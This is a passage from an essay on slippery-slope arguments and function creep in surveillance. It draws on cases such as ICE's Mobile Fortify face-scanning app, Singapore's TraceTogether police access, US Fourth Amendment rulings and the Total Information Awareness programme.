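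The Delhi Police similarly cited the missing-children judgment as their legal basis for matching faces in investigations. It is less clear whether anyone outside the police found this persuasive, given the legal notice and the later lawsuits.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from the first use. Volokh points out that a policy's benefits are often easier to see than its harms, and that the officials who publish the results tend to be the ones who wanted the policy. The invented agency reports each year how many children it has traced. The reports leave out how many of those children would have turned up anyway, and how many people now avoid the shelter because staff photograph them there. A resident who reads six of these reports may well conclude that face search works and does no harm.

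These effects depend on publicity, because people cannot draw conclusions from an approval or annual report they have never heard of. That gives the fourth premise some support here. But the effect Volokh describes comes from official approval, not just from people knowing that the system exists. If a company developed face search openly but without any vote or court order, the public would have much less to infer from.

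### Steps too small to fight

In Volokh's third kind of slope, people don't bother to resist a small step. This can happen without any change in costs or attitudes. His example is a bill to ban .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters won't spend much time on it, and they will probably go along if politicians and newspapers they trust support the ban. Journalists also pay less attention to later steps, since the sixth in a series makes a duller story than the first. People who object to a small step risk looking like fanatics, while its supporters often don't mind looking keen.

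This favours only those small changes that influential institutions support, or that a determined minority wants more strongly than the majority opposes them. If a subject is already controversial, as abortion is in the United States, five small steps may provoke more total opposition than one big one.

A long series of steps can also change which option looks moderate. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992), which Volokh cites, half of the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one thought the mid-priced one was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-priced camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Once the city has face search for missing children, the options at the next meeting may be to leave the system as it is, let police use it for murder inquiries, or connect it to every camera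 in town. Allowing its use for murder inquiries then looks like the compromise because closing the system isn't among the options.

The spread of police facial recognition in Britain from vans to lampposts to handheld scanners looks like a slippery slope of small changes, but inattention is a poor explanation for it. Campaign groups raised the alarm, as Volokh expects them to, and the expansion went ahead because ministers openly wanted it.

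### Do categories stretch?

Psychologists have tested a simpler idea, that putting one thing into a category makes it easier to put similar things there too. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, ran three experiments on how people judge slippery slope arguments. People were more likely to put the start and end of a slope in the same category when the two were similar, and doing so was associated with finding the argument stronger. For example, classifying cannabis as a legal drug makes it a little easier to put other drugs in that category, especially those most like cannabis.

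This agrees with Rossman's model, in which the police gain more if residents think of face search as public safety technology rather than as child protection. The experiments also suggest that the category itself can grow.

Little research has followed. Anderson and colleagues' *And the Next Thing You Know* (2025) counts only a few lines of experimental work on the subject. One of them, by Matthew Haigh and colleagues (2016), found that people rate a slippery slope argument as more persuasive when its conclusion seems to fit what the speaker already believes. All this research measures how convincing people find an argument, not whether they would accept the next use of a camera. People who find the argument convincing could even be less likely to accept the next use, because they have a good reason to oppose the first step.

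An experiment from outside this literature shows that people can shift the boundary between categories. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the experimenters cut the share of blue dots from half to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the experimenters warned them about this and paid them to resist it. In another version, people reviewed research proposals, and as unethical proposals became rare, they began to reject ones they would previously have passed.

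In that experiment, people became stricter as bad examples became rarer. The critics fear the reverse, that each intrusion will seem milder as intrusions become common. The experiment makes this plausible because it shows that people judge a case partly by the cases around it. However, deciding whether a dot is blue is very different from deciding whether the police should search a crowd.

### Objections to slippery slope reasoning

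The oldest objection is that people can draw a line. In the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg's version, people who trust their democracy to stop now can trust it to stop later, so they need not stop yet. Volokh answers that the people who decide are not the same each time. The 14% who wanted limited cameras could draw the line, but people who did not want it there outvoted them.

Another objection is that slippery slope reasoning would rule out things most people accept. Any police force might one day serve a police state, but few people conclude that cities should have no police. The philosopher David Enoch made a related objection in 2001. He argued that people are bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so anyone who starts using the good ones will slide into using the bad ones, and it would be better to use none. Corner and Hahn (2007), in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope*,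 replied that this fails both as an argument and as a description of how people reason. If people do consider how likely each step is, as the later experiments suggest, they are better at judging these arguments than Enoch supposed.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette accepts in *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005) that what people do now shapes what they and their institutions will do later. But he thinks slippery slope arguments are a poor way to express this, because they are often fallacious, people mostly use them to defend existing arrangements, and whatever is sound in them can be said in another way. This is good advice for critics of open development, since a council can check a specific claim, such as "the police will be able to load their custody photographs into this system on the day it opens," more easily than "this will normalize surveillance."

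Refusing the first step also does harm, because children whom the agency would have traced stay missing. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, meaning that people reject a measure most of them think is good because enough of them fear what will follow. He also concedes that refusing A may sometimes bring about B, if voters get angry at the inaction.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman's reply mainly improves the argument. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, they point out that actions in law and public policy usually need a justification, so the slope runs from one argument to the next. This is close to Beetham's point, since the police can reuse only the reasons that residents had for approving face search.

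The council can therefore reduce the risk of a slippery slope by carefully choosing the reason it gives for approving the system. Rizzo and Whitman's account fits the camera vote less well, because the 18% responded to a price rather than to an argument about surveillance.

### How American search law can turn familiarity into permission

Judges face the same slippery slope when their legal test depends on what people are used to. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment applies only if their conduct legally counts as a "search". To decide that, courts for a long time mainly asked whether the police had trespassed on someone's property.

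In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had conducted a search when they recorded a man's phone calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. Courts have since used the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which is whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

Under that test, how familiar people are with a practice can affect whether it counts as a search. In *Smith* the judges doubted that callers expected the numbers they dialled to stay secret, partly because customers saw their long-distance calls listed on the monthly bill. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) police flew over a man's fenced yard at 1,000 feet and saw marijuana plants. The Court held that this was not a search, because private and commercial flights were routine and anyone on board could have looked down.

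*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) made the idea part of a legal rule. Federal agents had used a thermal imager to detect heat from the lamps over Danny Kyllo's marijuana plants in his Oregon house. The Supreme Court ruled for Kyllo, five to four. Justice Scalia wrote that the police conduct a search when they use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that they could once have learned only by going in. The phrase "not in general public use" suggests that the protection might lapse once enough people own the device.

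Justice Stevens, dissenting, called this criterion somewhat perverse because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as such equipment spreads. He added that anyone could already rent a thermal imager by calling a toll-free number. Since 2014 people have been able to buy one that clips onto a phone. If courts took the phrase literally, a thermal scan that was unlawful in 2001 could be lawful now, although Congress has passed no law permitting it and nobody has decided that it should be lawful.

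Critics call the *Katz* test circular because courts protect what people expect, but people's expectations depend partly on what courts protect and what the police already do. A footnote in *Smith* illustrates the problem with an extreme example. If the government announced on national television that it would enter any home without a warrant, people might stop expecting privacy at home, and courts would then have to ask what people ought to expect.

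Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested this in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. They surveyed Americans shortly before and after the ruling, and again one and two years later. Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly, but only among the 40% who had heard of the ruling, and the rise had disappeared a year later.

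This also casts some doubt on Volokh's attitude-altering slope. If a unanimous and widely reported ruling changed opinion only temporarily, a city council's vote to approve a child-finding system probably does not change it much by itself. But the ruling protected privacy, and one that reduced privacy might have had a different effect. People may also learn more from a phone bill that arrives every month than from a single day's news.

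### Carpenter and Chatrie

The Supreme Court has recently treated the spread of phones as a reason to protect people more, although it had treated the spread of aircraft as a reason to protect them less. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), decided five to four, police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. The government argued that he had shared this information with his phone company, just as callers share the numbers they dial. The Court answered that people can hardly live without a phone, so they do not share the information voluntarily in any meaningful sense.

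The judges also used the period before digital records as their standard of comparison. Police then could not, in practice, follow a person's every movement for weeks, and people had reasonably relied on that.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones inside a given area at a given time. Google first produced anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. The police narrowed the list to nine, then to three, and asked for the names of those three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

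The Court held, six to three, that this was a search. The government had argued that two hours of data reveals little, and that users had chosen to turn on Google's Location History, which only about a third of account holders had done. Justice Kagan replied that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private, and that Google had repeatedly pressed people to turn the service on without telling them how much it would record. She included protest marches and political rallies among the places police could watch this way. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

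By then geofence warrants were common. Google had received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the critics' reasoning, such routine use should have made judges more willing to accept the warrants. The majority did not treat that use as a reason for people to expect less privacy, and Kagan wrote that new technology "should not transform" what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. Hartzog and colleagues' account therefore fits how judges treated phone numbers and aircraft, but not how the Court has treated location data since 2018.

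The majority behind this reasoning is narrow, though, since only four other justices joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would abandon *Katz* and rely on property rights alone, because he finds no basis for that test in the Constitution's text or history, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). A property test would end the circularity, since what a person owns does not depend on what that person expects. It might do little for a demonstrator, who has no obvious property right in a photograph someone else took.

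*Chatrie* does not settle the demonstrators' case either. Their lawyer could argue that face search, like location data, lets the police look back at everyone who was present. The police would reply that the marchers had shown their faces in a public street, and could quote the Court's 1973 remark that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be "a mystery to the world". Kagan distinguished an earlier case about following a car partly because the car had stayed on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. Searching photographs from one march looks more like following the car, but searching a city-wide archive of faces looks more like tracking the phone.

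### Blocking the slide in the missing-children city

When one use leads to the next by making it cheaper, the most reliable way to prevent this is to keep the next use expensive. Volokh suggests buying cameras that are incompatible with the technology the next use requires. That is harder with face search, because the police need no new software, only different photographs and records. The city would have to control which photographs and records go into the system. If the agency keeps only missing children's pictures on file and nobody else can add any, a search for an adult demonstrator returns nothing useful.

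Google did something comparable in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This kind of limit still works if people stop disapproving of the use, although a company or a city can pay to undo it.

If a disappointing first use might create pressure for a wider one, the council can decide in advance what would count as failure. It could approve the system for three years and let it lapse unless independent evaluators conclude that it has found children whom ordinary police work would have missed. Those who want to continue would then have to justify doing so, and residents would not have to choose between a system that barely works and a bigger one.

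To keep people from inferring that what is legal is right, the council can write down its reason for approving the system and name the uses that the reason does not cover, including demonstrations. This is worth doing, but Volokh gives a reason for caution. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court expressly refused to decide whether people have a broad right to control the use of their name and likeness, yet lawyers regularly cite the case as if it had decided that they do. A written limit will help a judge who reads it more than members of the public who only partly remember it. The council could also require the police to justify any search of their own without relying on the agency's approval. The Delhi Police's 2020 answer would not have met that requirement.

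Small extensions to a system are easier to notice when they are listed together. Each time someone proposes one, officials could publish it with a list of all the earlier ones, and the council could vote on the whole system, with the option of closing it. Campaign groups would then have one large vote to contest every few years instead of a dozen small ones.

These rules don't help much if the council can repeal them as easily as it can pass the extension. Volokh thinks a constitutional right is useful partly because people who trust the courts to block B can vote for A without fear of B. Few cities can offer that, but some can require a larger majority. If Volokh's voters had needed two-thirds to approve face recognition, and two-thirds to abolish that requirement, B would have failed with 60% support, and the 14% who wanted only limited cameras could safely have voted for them.

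## When a system built for one purpose is put to another

The rules suggested for the missing-children city assume that somebody asks before using the system in a new way, but a police chief might not ask. If the agency's manager just gives detectives a login, the council has nothing to vote on, and residents have nothing to oppose until someone finds out. Whether resistance is a real barrier to misuse, as the third premise holds, therefore depends on how new uses begin.

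Governments openly built systems at American airports and on Singaporean phones for purposes that most people accepted, and officials then used the records for something else. Singapore's parliament restricted this reuse within a month of the public learning of it. The American reuse is still growing.

### What Koops means by function creep

Koops, a Dutch professor of law and technology, complained in 2021 that writers on technology use the term "function creep" freely but seldom define it. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, and calls the change "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

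A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. In the invented city, that is tracing lost children. A change is transformative if it alters the kind of thing the system does, so tracing twice as many children would not count. A change is imperceptible if it looks like more of the same while it is happening. People have good grounds to dispute a change that is both, because the system now serves a different purpose and nobody debated whether it should.

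Koops also asks why authors call the expansion of a system "function creep" rather than "innovation", since either term could describe a system that does something new. He answers that "creep" is an accusation. A critic who uses the word claims that seemingly steady growth contains a jump, and demands a debate about it. If the child-protection agency announced that it would like to search for lost dementia patients, and residents argued about it and agreed, the system would have a new use, but a critic could hardly call it creep.

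The gradualness that makes creep objectionable also makes it hard to fight, because opponents may never have a clear moment to object. When they do object, officials can reply that they are doing what they have always done, and the opponents then have to prove that a distinct change took place.

The researcher Arif Kornweitz doubts that "creep" is the right word. According to *Function creep*, a summary of his essay by the German research group KIM, he thinks algorithmic systems normally change function because their builders design them to do many things. His essay, which the AI Now Institute published, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to a site and later tracks attendance or checks for face masks. His view fits face search, which works the same way whoever is looking for whom. But governments commit themselves to particular purposes in laws, privacy notices and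 ministers' promises, and a later use can be compared with those commitments even when the software could always have served both purposes.

### From the departure gate to the street

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built the Traveler Verification Service to check that travellers are the people named in their documents. Congress had authorized a biometric system to record when foreigners enter and leave the country. A camera photographs a passenger at the gate, and the software compares the picture with passport, visa and other photographs the government already holds. For a departing flight, it needs to search only photographs of people on the passenger list.

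CBP developed this system openly, through years of pilot projects, rule-making and published privacy reviews. American citizens could ask for an officer to check their documents instead, and CBP promised to delete their gate photographs within 12 hours.

Since about June 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, have searched the same service with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, biographical details and whether the person is under an order of removal. If it finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app searches for the prints in IDENT, the US government's largest store of biometric records. The app also searches Border Patrol's enforcement databases. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, says the app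 apparently also searches photographs from Trusted Traveler programmes, which speed people through airport queues.

In one of the leaked emails that revealed the app, ICE described it as a tool for "identity verification". That is roughly what happens at the airport, because the passenger has claimed to be someone on a short list. But ICE told officers on the street to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". That is face identification, and the search covers more than 250 million records, according to ICE's plan for a version for local police.

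Suppose again that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Someone who is not on the list for a 300-seat flight would have a 0.03% chance of a false match at the gate. A search of 250 million records would produce about 250 false matches for the same face. CBP would presumably set a far stricter threshold for such a large search, but even at one false match in a billion comparisons, a person with no record would have about a 22% chance of matching someone else's. The real error rates will differ, but moving from the gate to the street is the kind of change Koops has in mind, and the phrase "identity verification" obscures it.

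### How the public found out

Little of this became public through government announcements. The technology news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked emails. In its article *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said that Congress had never authorized the department to use face recognition this way.

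Members of the House homeland security committee wrote to the secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE and CBP, objecting that officers were using the app while it was still in beta testing, according to 404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE's New Facial Recognition App*. Nine Democratic senators asked ICE in September 2025 to stop using it. In October, CBP confirmed that agents were using it, while DHS said it was "not going to confirm or deny" its methods, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

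The rules for using the app became public when a records request produced a privacy threshold analysis, a short internal form officials use to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported, based on this form, that people cannot decline a scan and that the government keeps their photographs for 15 years, regardless of citizenship and even if the photographs match nothing.

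In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, or about 500 times a day since its launch. WIRED reported the same total the following month. This total doesn't measure how often the app identified the right person. According to the complaint, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who had told them he was a citizen but had no identification on him, and put him in an unmarked car. They released him after scanning his face and confirming his citizenship.

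The department did disclose some facts itself, in the inventory of AI systems that federal agencies must publish. It named the supplier as NEC, the Japanese company behind the early British police systems. It also listed several safeguards as unfinished, including an impact assessment, independent review and a way for people to appeal, although officers were already using the app. The inventory is a good example of routine, mandatory disclosure working, though it informed the public only after the scanning had begun.

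In June 2026 the plan to give local police a version of the app became public. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported it from an internal document. Biometric Update found the document on ICE's website under the file name "developerPrivacyPolicy.pdf" (*ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*). More than 1,100 local agencies have agreements that let their officers do some immigration work under ICE's direction. An officer would photograph someone and receive either an instruction not to detain them or a reference code for contacting ICE.

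It isn't clear how new this app is. Cox calls it a second app, while Biometric Update believes it is Mobile Fortify. ICE gave its launch date as 24 September 2025 on a form that also described it as still in development. The Tracking Project lists a similar app for local police, Mobile Identify, which CBP launched by November 2025. Local officers may therefore have been scanning faces for months before anyone published the plan.

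### Who could have said no

In 2023, the department had limited its own use of facial recognition through Directive 026-11, which required bias testing and oversight by its privacy and civil rights offices. Officials had called these the most extensive safeguards of any federal agency. The department had rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, according to the complaint described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. According to The Tracking Project's summary, WIRED found that officials approved Mobile Fortify after removing these limits and dismantling central privacy reviews.

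Even if the directive had been kept, Gutierrez could not have relied on it in the back of the car, because it gave citizens a right to opt out only of uses outside law enforcement. It was still useful because it made other offices review a system, which gave officials with no stake in arrests a chance to object. Removing it required no vote in Congress or public consultation.

ICE's privacy office reviewed the version for local police and approved it for three years, while acknowledging that officers would not know people's citizenship when scanning them. The office decided that existing documents, including the published privacy assessment for the Traveler Verification Service, covered the new use. Lawmakers who have investigated Mobile Fortify say it needs its own assessment.

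The best evidence in the American case that openness made the reuse easier is that ICE relied on an assessment CBP had written and published. The assessment covered cameras at airport gates, but ICE relied on it for a deputy's handheld camera at a traffic stop. The critics would expect something like this, although the acceptance that carried over was on paper and did not require the public to have changed its mind. Publication probably did not matter much, since an unpublished assessment could have served ICE just as well inside the department.

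Illinois and Chicago sued on 12 January 2026, arguing that federal agents had exceeded their legal powers during Operation Midway Blitz, the deportation campaign in Chicago in autumn 2025. Face scanning takes up about six of the 103 pages of the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which also covers warrantless arrests and tear gas. The government moved to dismiss the case in March, and the judge heard argument in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. The court has not yet ruled on any of their claims.

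On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring it. She wrote that many agents had left Illinois by the time the plaintiffs sued, leaving only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct". Miller (2026), in *Isabel's afternoon roundup*, quotes the Chicago Sun-Times's report that Ellis did not condone the agents' actions and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to refile. The Chicago Focal's *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that she advised them to narrow their claims to policies that agents are actively enforcing at that time. Face scanning might qualify if agents are still using the app in Illinois.

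The suit shows how slowly resistance can work against a use that begins quietly. Agents began scanning in about June 2025, the state sued seven months later, and more than ten months after that a judge ruled without deciding whether the scans were lawful. The app had many opponents, including senators, a state governor and the country's third-largest city, but none of them had a veto over it, so their objections could not delay it.

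A defender of the third premise could reply that officials dared to launch Mobile Fortify only because travellers had spent years getting used to cameras at airports. Nobody outside the department can rule this out. But officials who expect the public to accept something usually have little reason to hide it. The department refused to confirm that the app existed even after reporters had published its emails, which suggests that it expected an outcry and went ahead anyway.

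Resistance may matter more in the plan for local police. ICE can order its own officers to use an app, but a sheriff has to choose to sign an agreement, and voters can remove the sheriff. The plan reaches more than a thousand agencies because that many local officials have already signed, many of them in places where the deportation campaign is popular. In those counties the public may well accept the new use even if airport cameras did nothing to persuade them.

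### A promise about contact tracing

Singapore's government launched the TraceTogether app on 20 March 2020 to find people who had spent time near someone infected with Covid-19. Phones with the app exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. Each phone kept a log of the codes it had received and deleted old entries after a few weeks. If a user tested positive, the health ministry asked for the log, and only the ministry could work out whose phones had sent the codes.

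Apple and Google designed a different system, which many European countries adopted. Each phone downloaded the codes of infected users and checked for a match itself, so no government office held a list of anyone's contacts. Singapore needed names because it wanted its human tracers to phone people. The police could therefore get names too, if they had the legal power to request the logs.

The government was open about almost everything else. It published the code behind the app in April 2020. In June it announced a wearable token for people without a suitable phone. After tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the token, the government invited outside engineers to take one apart and check that it could not track anyone's location. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, told reporters on 8 June that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period."

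By then the police had already sought TraceTogether data for a murder investigation. They asked for it in May 2020 under the Criminal Procedure Code, which lets them order people to hand over almost any information relevant to a crime. They got nothing useful, because the suspect had not installed the app. Balakrishnan later said that he had not thought of the Code when he made his promise, and that he realized the mistake in October, after a member of the public asked him about it.

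The public learned of it on 4 January 2021, when Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, confirmed in reply to a question in Parliament that police could use the data for criminal investigations. The government changed the privacy statement on the app's website at about the same time. By then nearly four in five residents had the app or a token, and many had signed up because of the original promise.

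Publishing the code had not helped anyone foresee this, because an engineer could not learn about police powers under the Criminal Procedure Code by inspecting the software or the token. A lawyer who asked which existing powers applied to the logs would have found the problem quickly, but the government had asked engineers to look instead. The minister's mistake seems to have been honest. That makes the case more worrying for anyone relying on a benign sponsor, because the health effort's good intentions did not limit what the police could legally demand.

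### What the law of 2021 changed

Singaporeans complained loudly, and some said they would turn off Bluetooth or leave their tokens at home. Balakrishnan apologized. On 8 January the government announced it would restrict police access by law, and on 2 February Parliament passed the restriction as an urgent amendment to its Covid-19 legislation.

Under the amended law, police could use contact-tracing data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping, serious sexual offences and drug trafficking that carries the death penalty. An official who used it for anything else could go to prison for up to two years. The restriction overrode the Criminal Procedure Code, and the government had to delete the data once it no longer needed it for the pandemic.

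The law fell well short of the original promise of June 2020, which allowed no police use, because it explicitly legalized a limited version of the reuse. The opposition Workers' Party said it would have preferred no police access but supported the bill because it was better than what the Code already allowed. Parliament left the Code unchanged, so the next health app will need its own exception to limit police access.

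The government had a practical reason to give way so quickly. Contact tracing works only if people carry the device and keep it switched on. If a quarter of users had stopped, the app could have detected only about 56% as many close contacts, because both people in a pair must be running it (0.75 × 0.75). Residents could therefore resist without relying on elections or courts, in a country where one party has governed since 1959. A person whom ICE stops in Chicago cannot resist by switching off a device.

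People's behaviour gives less support to this explanation. Ministers reported that only a few hundred people asked the government to delete their data in the month after the announcement, while several hundred thousand more joined. But the government had already said it would require the app or a token for entry to shops, workplaces and other public places, and it did so in May 2021. Many of those who joined may have disliked the police's access but seen no point in refusing. The possibility that people would stop cooperating was probably enough to move ministers, even though few did.

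Australia's federal parliament banned police from using data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing app in May 2020, within weeks of the launch. Western Australia ran a separate check-in app without such a law, and its police used the records in criminal investigations. The state's premier, the head of its elected government, asked them to stop, but they declined because the practice was lawful. The police stopped only after the state parliament banned the practice in June 2021.

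Even a statute can fail if officials ignore it. Police in Mainz, Germany, investigating a fatal fall outside a restaurant in November 2021, obtained check-in data about 21 possible witnesses from the Luca app through the local health office. German law prohibited this, and the prosecutors apologized when it became public. Still, because a rule already existed, nobody had to argue first about whether the use was proper.

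### What the openness of the first system contributed

In both cases, the new use began with officials using powers they already had or had just given themselves. The Singaporean police asked for TraceTogether data within about two months of the launch, which is too soon for people's familiarity with the system to explain much. The first request came before the minister's promise, so the promise cannot have softened anyone's objection to it.

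Openness more clearly helped the objectors. Singaporeans could quote Balakrishnan's words back to him, and the scandal was the gap between those words and Tan's answer. Because CBP had published its airport rules, Illinois and Chicago could contrast the opt-outs and deletion rules at airports with the 15 years of storage that follows a street scan. The contrast led to a new law in Singapore but has so far led to nothing in Illinois. A public promise gives objectors an argument, but how much that argument achieves depends on whether officials need anything from them.

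Open and benign development can also help a later misuse by persuading people to hand over their data, which the critics' four premises leave out. Millions of Singaporeans would not have carried a tracking token for the police, and few frequent flyers would have paid to join a photographic database for street arrests. Both groups took part because the first purpose was good and the sponsor seemed trustworthy. The later user then gets data that nobody could easily have collected for the later purpose. A secret developer can sometimes take photographs from the internet instead, as the company Clearview AI did, but it cannot get people to wear a Bluetooth token without telling them that it exists.

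This effect provides the means of misuse and doesn't require any change in what people think is acceptable. Travellers may object to Mobile Fortify as strongly as they would have on the first day of the airport cameras, but their photographs are still in the database. Public campaigns for a benign first use do some harm of this kind whenever the sponsor keeps the data and another body has the power to demand it. The usual remedies, debate and consultation, don't address this harm, because people can sincerely consent to the first use and still supply the data for the next.

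Deleting the data addresses the risk that it will be reused for another purpose. In February 2023 Singapore ended the everyday requirement to use TraceTogether, and the government said it had deleted the identifiable records, except those connected with one murder case. By contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security wants a single system for searching the faces, fingerprints and iris scans its agencies have collected, according to WIRED. A photograph that an officer took in Chicago in 2025 will be available to that system until 2040.

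## What happens when a capability is developed in secret

American travellers and Singaporean phone users at least knew that the airport cameras and the tracing app existed. The fourth premise, that resistance would have been stronger without open development, depends on what would have happened instead, and sometimes somebody would have built the same capability in secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon announced a research programme to search everyday records for signs of terrorist plots, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls. Congress closed the public programme after about 20 months, but the secret collection lasted 14 years.

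### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, proposed Total Information Awareness (TIA) to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in October 2001. He reasoned that terrorists have to rent cars, buy tickets and move money before they attack, and that software might pick out their transactions from everyone else's. He first planned a classified programme. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), the work was made public instead, which helped to attract new ideas.

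DARPA put Poindexter in charge of its new Information Awareness Office in January 2002. Markoff (2002) reported the appointment a month later in the New York Times article *Chief Takes Over at Agency To Thwart Attacks on U.S*. That August, Poindexter described the office's projects at a DARPA conference in California and asked anyone with good ideas to send them in (Poindexter, 2002, *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*).

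In *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a budget analysis for Congress, Belasco (2003) counted 16 research projects in the office and sorted them into four groups.

| Group | Requested for 2003 | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | $53.0 million | Searching scattered databases as if they were one; recognizing people at a distance |
| Tools for decision-makers | $39.5 million | War games and forecasting, plus $10 million to join the projects into one prototype |
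| Machine translation | $35.5 million | Turning foreign speech and text into English |
| Protecting military information | $9.5 million | Defending networks and spotting planted falsehoods |

DARPA also paid for research on a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and the data. It would search the records to answer an analyst's question and return a summary without names. Only authorized users could get the names, and the device would keep a log that nobody could alter. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) raised the difficulty that data safe to release from each of two databases may identify people once someone merges them.

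For nine months there was little protest. Then, on 14 November 2002, William Safire, a conservative New York Times columnist, warned that every card purchase, prescription and email would go into a government file on every American. Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* quotes him as expecting this "in the next few weeks". That was far too soon, since DARPA, by its own account, was testing its software only on invented transactions and on intelligence that agencies already held.

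But DARPA had published enough for its critics to make a more careful case. On 25 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2002) gave journalists a list, taken from DARPA's website, of the kinds of records the system would cover, including medical, travel and veterinary ones. A Pentagon official had told reporters that TIA would cost $10 million that year, but that covered only the work to join the projects together. EPIC added up the related projects and got $112 million, and Belasco later put the whole office's cost at $137.5 million.

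In February 2003 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that threatened to cut off funding unless the administration explained the programme within 90 days. In its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), DARPA changed "Total" in the programme's name to "Terrorism" because the old name had given some people the impression that it would compile dossiers on citizens. In July the press learned that Poindexter's office was also planning a futures market in which analysts could bet on likely attacks, and he resigned soon afterwards.

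The Pentagon's own auditors thought that the critics had improved the programme's oversight. *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, found that DARPA had never assessed the programme's effect on privacy, and that the Pentagon had set up two oversight boards only after Congress and the public began asking questions.

Openness explains only part of the hostility. Poindexter had organized the secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s, and a jury had convicted him of felonies, though an appeals court later overturned the convictions. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed to a similar intelligence project, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, that continued undisturbed. Its sponsor described it on a public website, but it had a dull name and little publicity, and Poindexter was not involved. A programme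 can evidently be formally public and still attract little attention.

### What Congress ended and what it moved

On 24 September 2003, negotiators from the House and Senate agreed to stop funding TIA and told DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (Congressional Record, 2003) let four minor projects stay at DARPA and made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", described in a classified annex.

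Reporters noticed the exception immediately. A Senate aide told Fox News that secrecy rules barred disclosing which projects had moved, where they had gone or how much money went with them. In IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*, a lawyer at EPIC, which had campaigned against TIA, said that closing the office did not end the government's data mining but drove it "underground."

Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006) traced two of the projects to a research unit at NSA headquarters. The prototype that combined the tools became "Basketball", and a forecasting project called Genoa II became "Topsail". An executive at the contractor building the prototype told its subcontractors that there was a new sponsor, and another employee emailed colleagues telling them to refer to TIA as a programme that had ended. Harris later reported in Government Executive that the unit had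 dropped the privacy research and the permanent log of users' searches.

At a hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked intelligence chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. Two of them said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, offered to answer in closed session.

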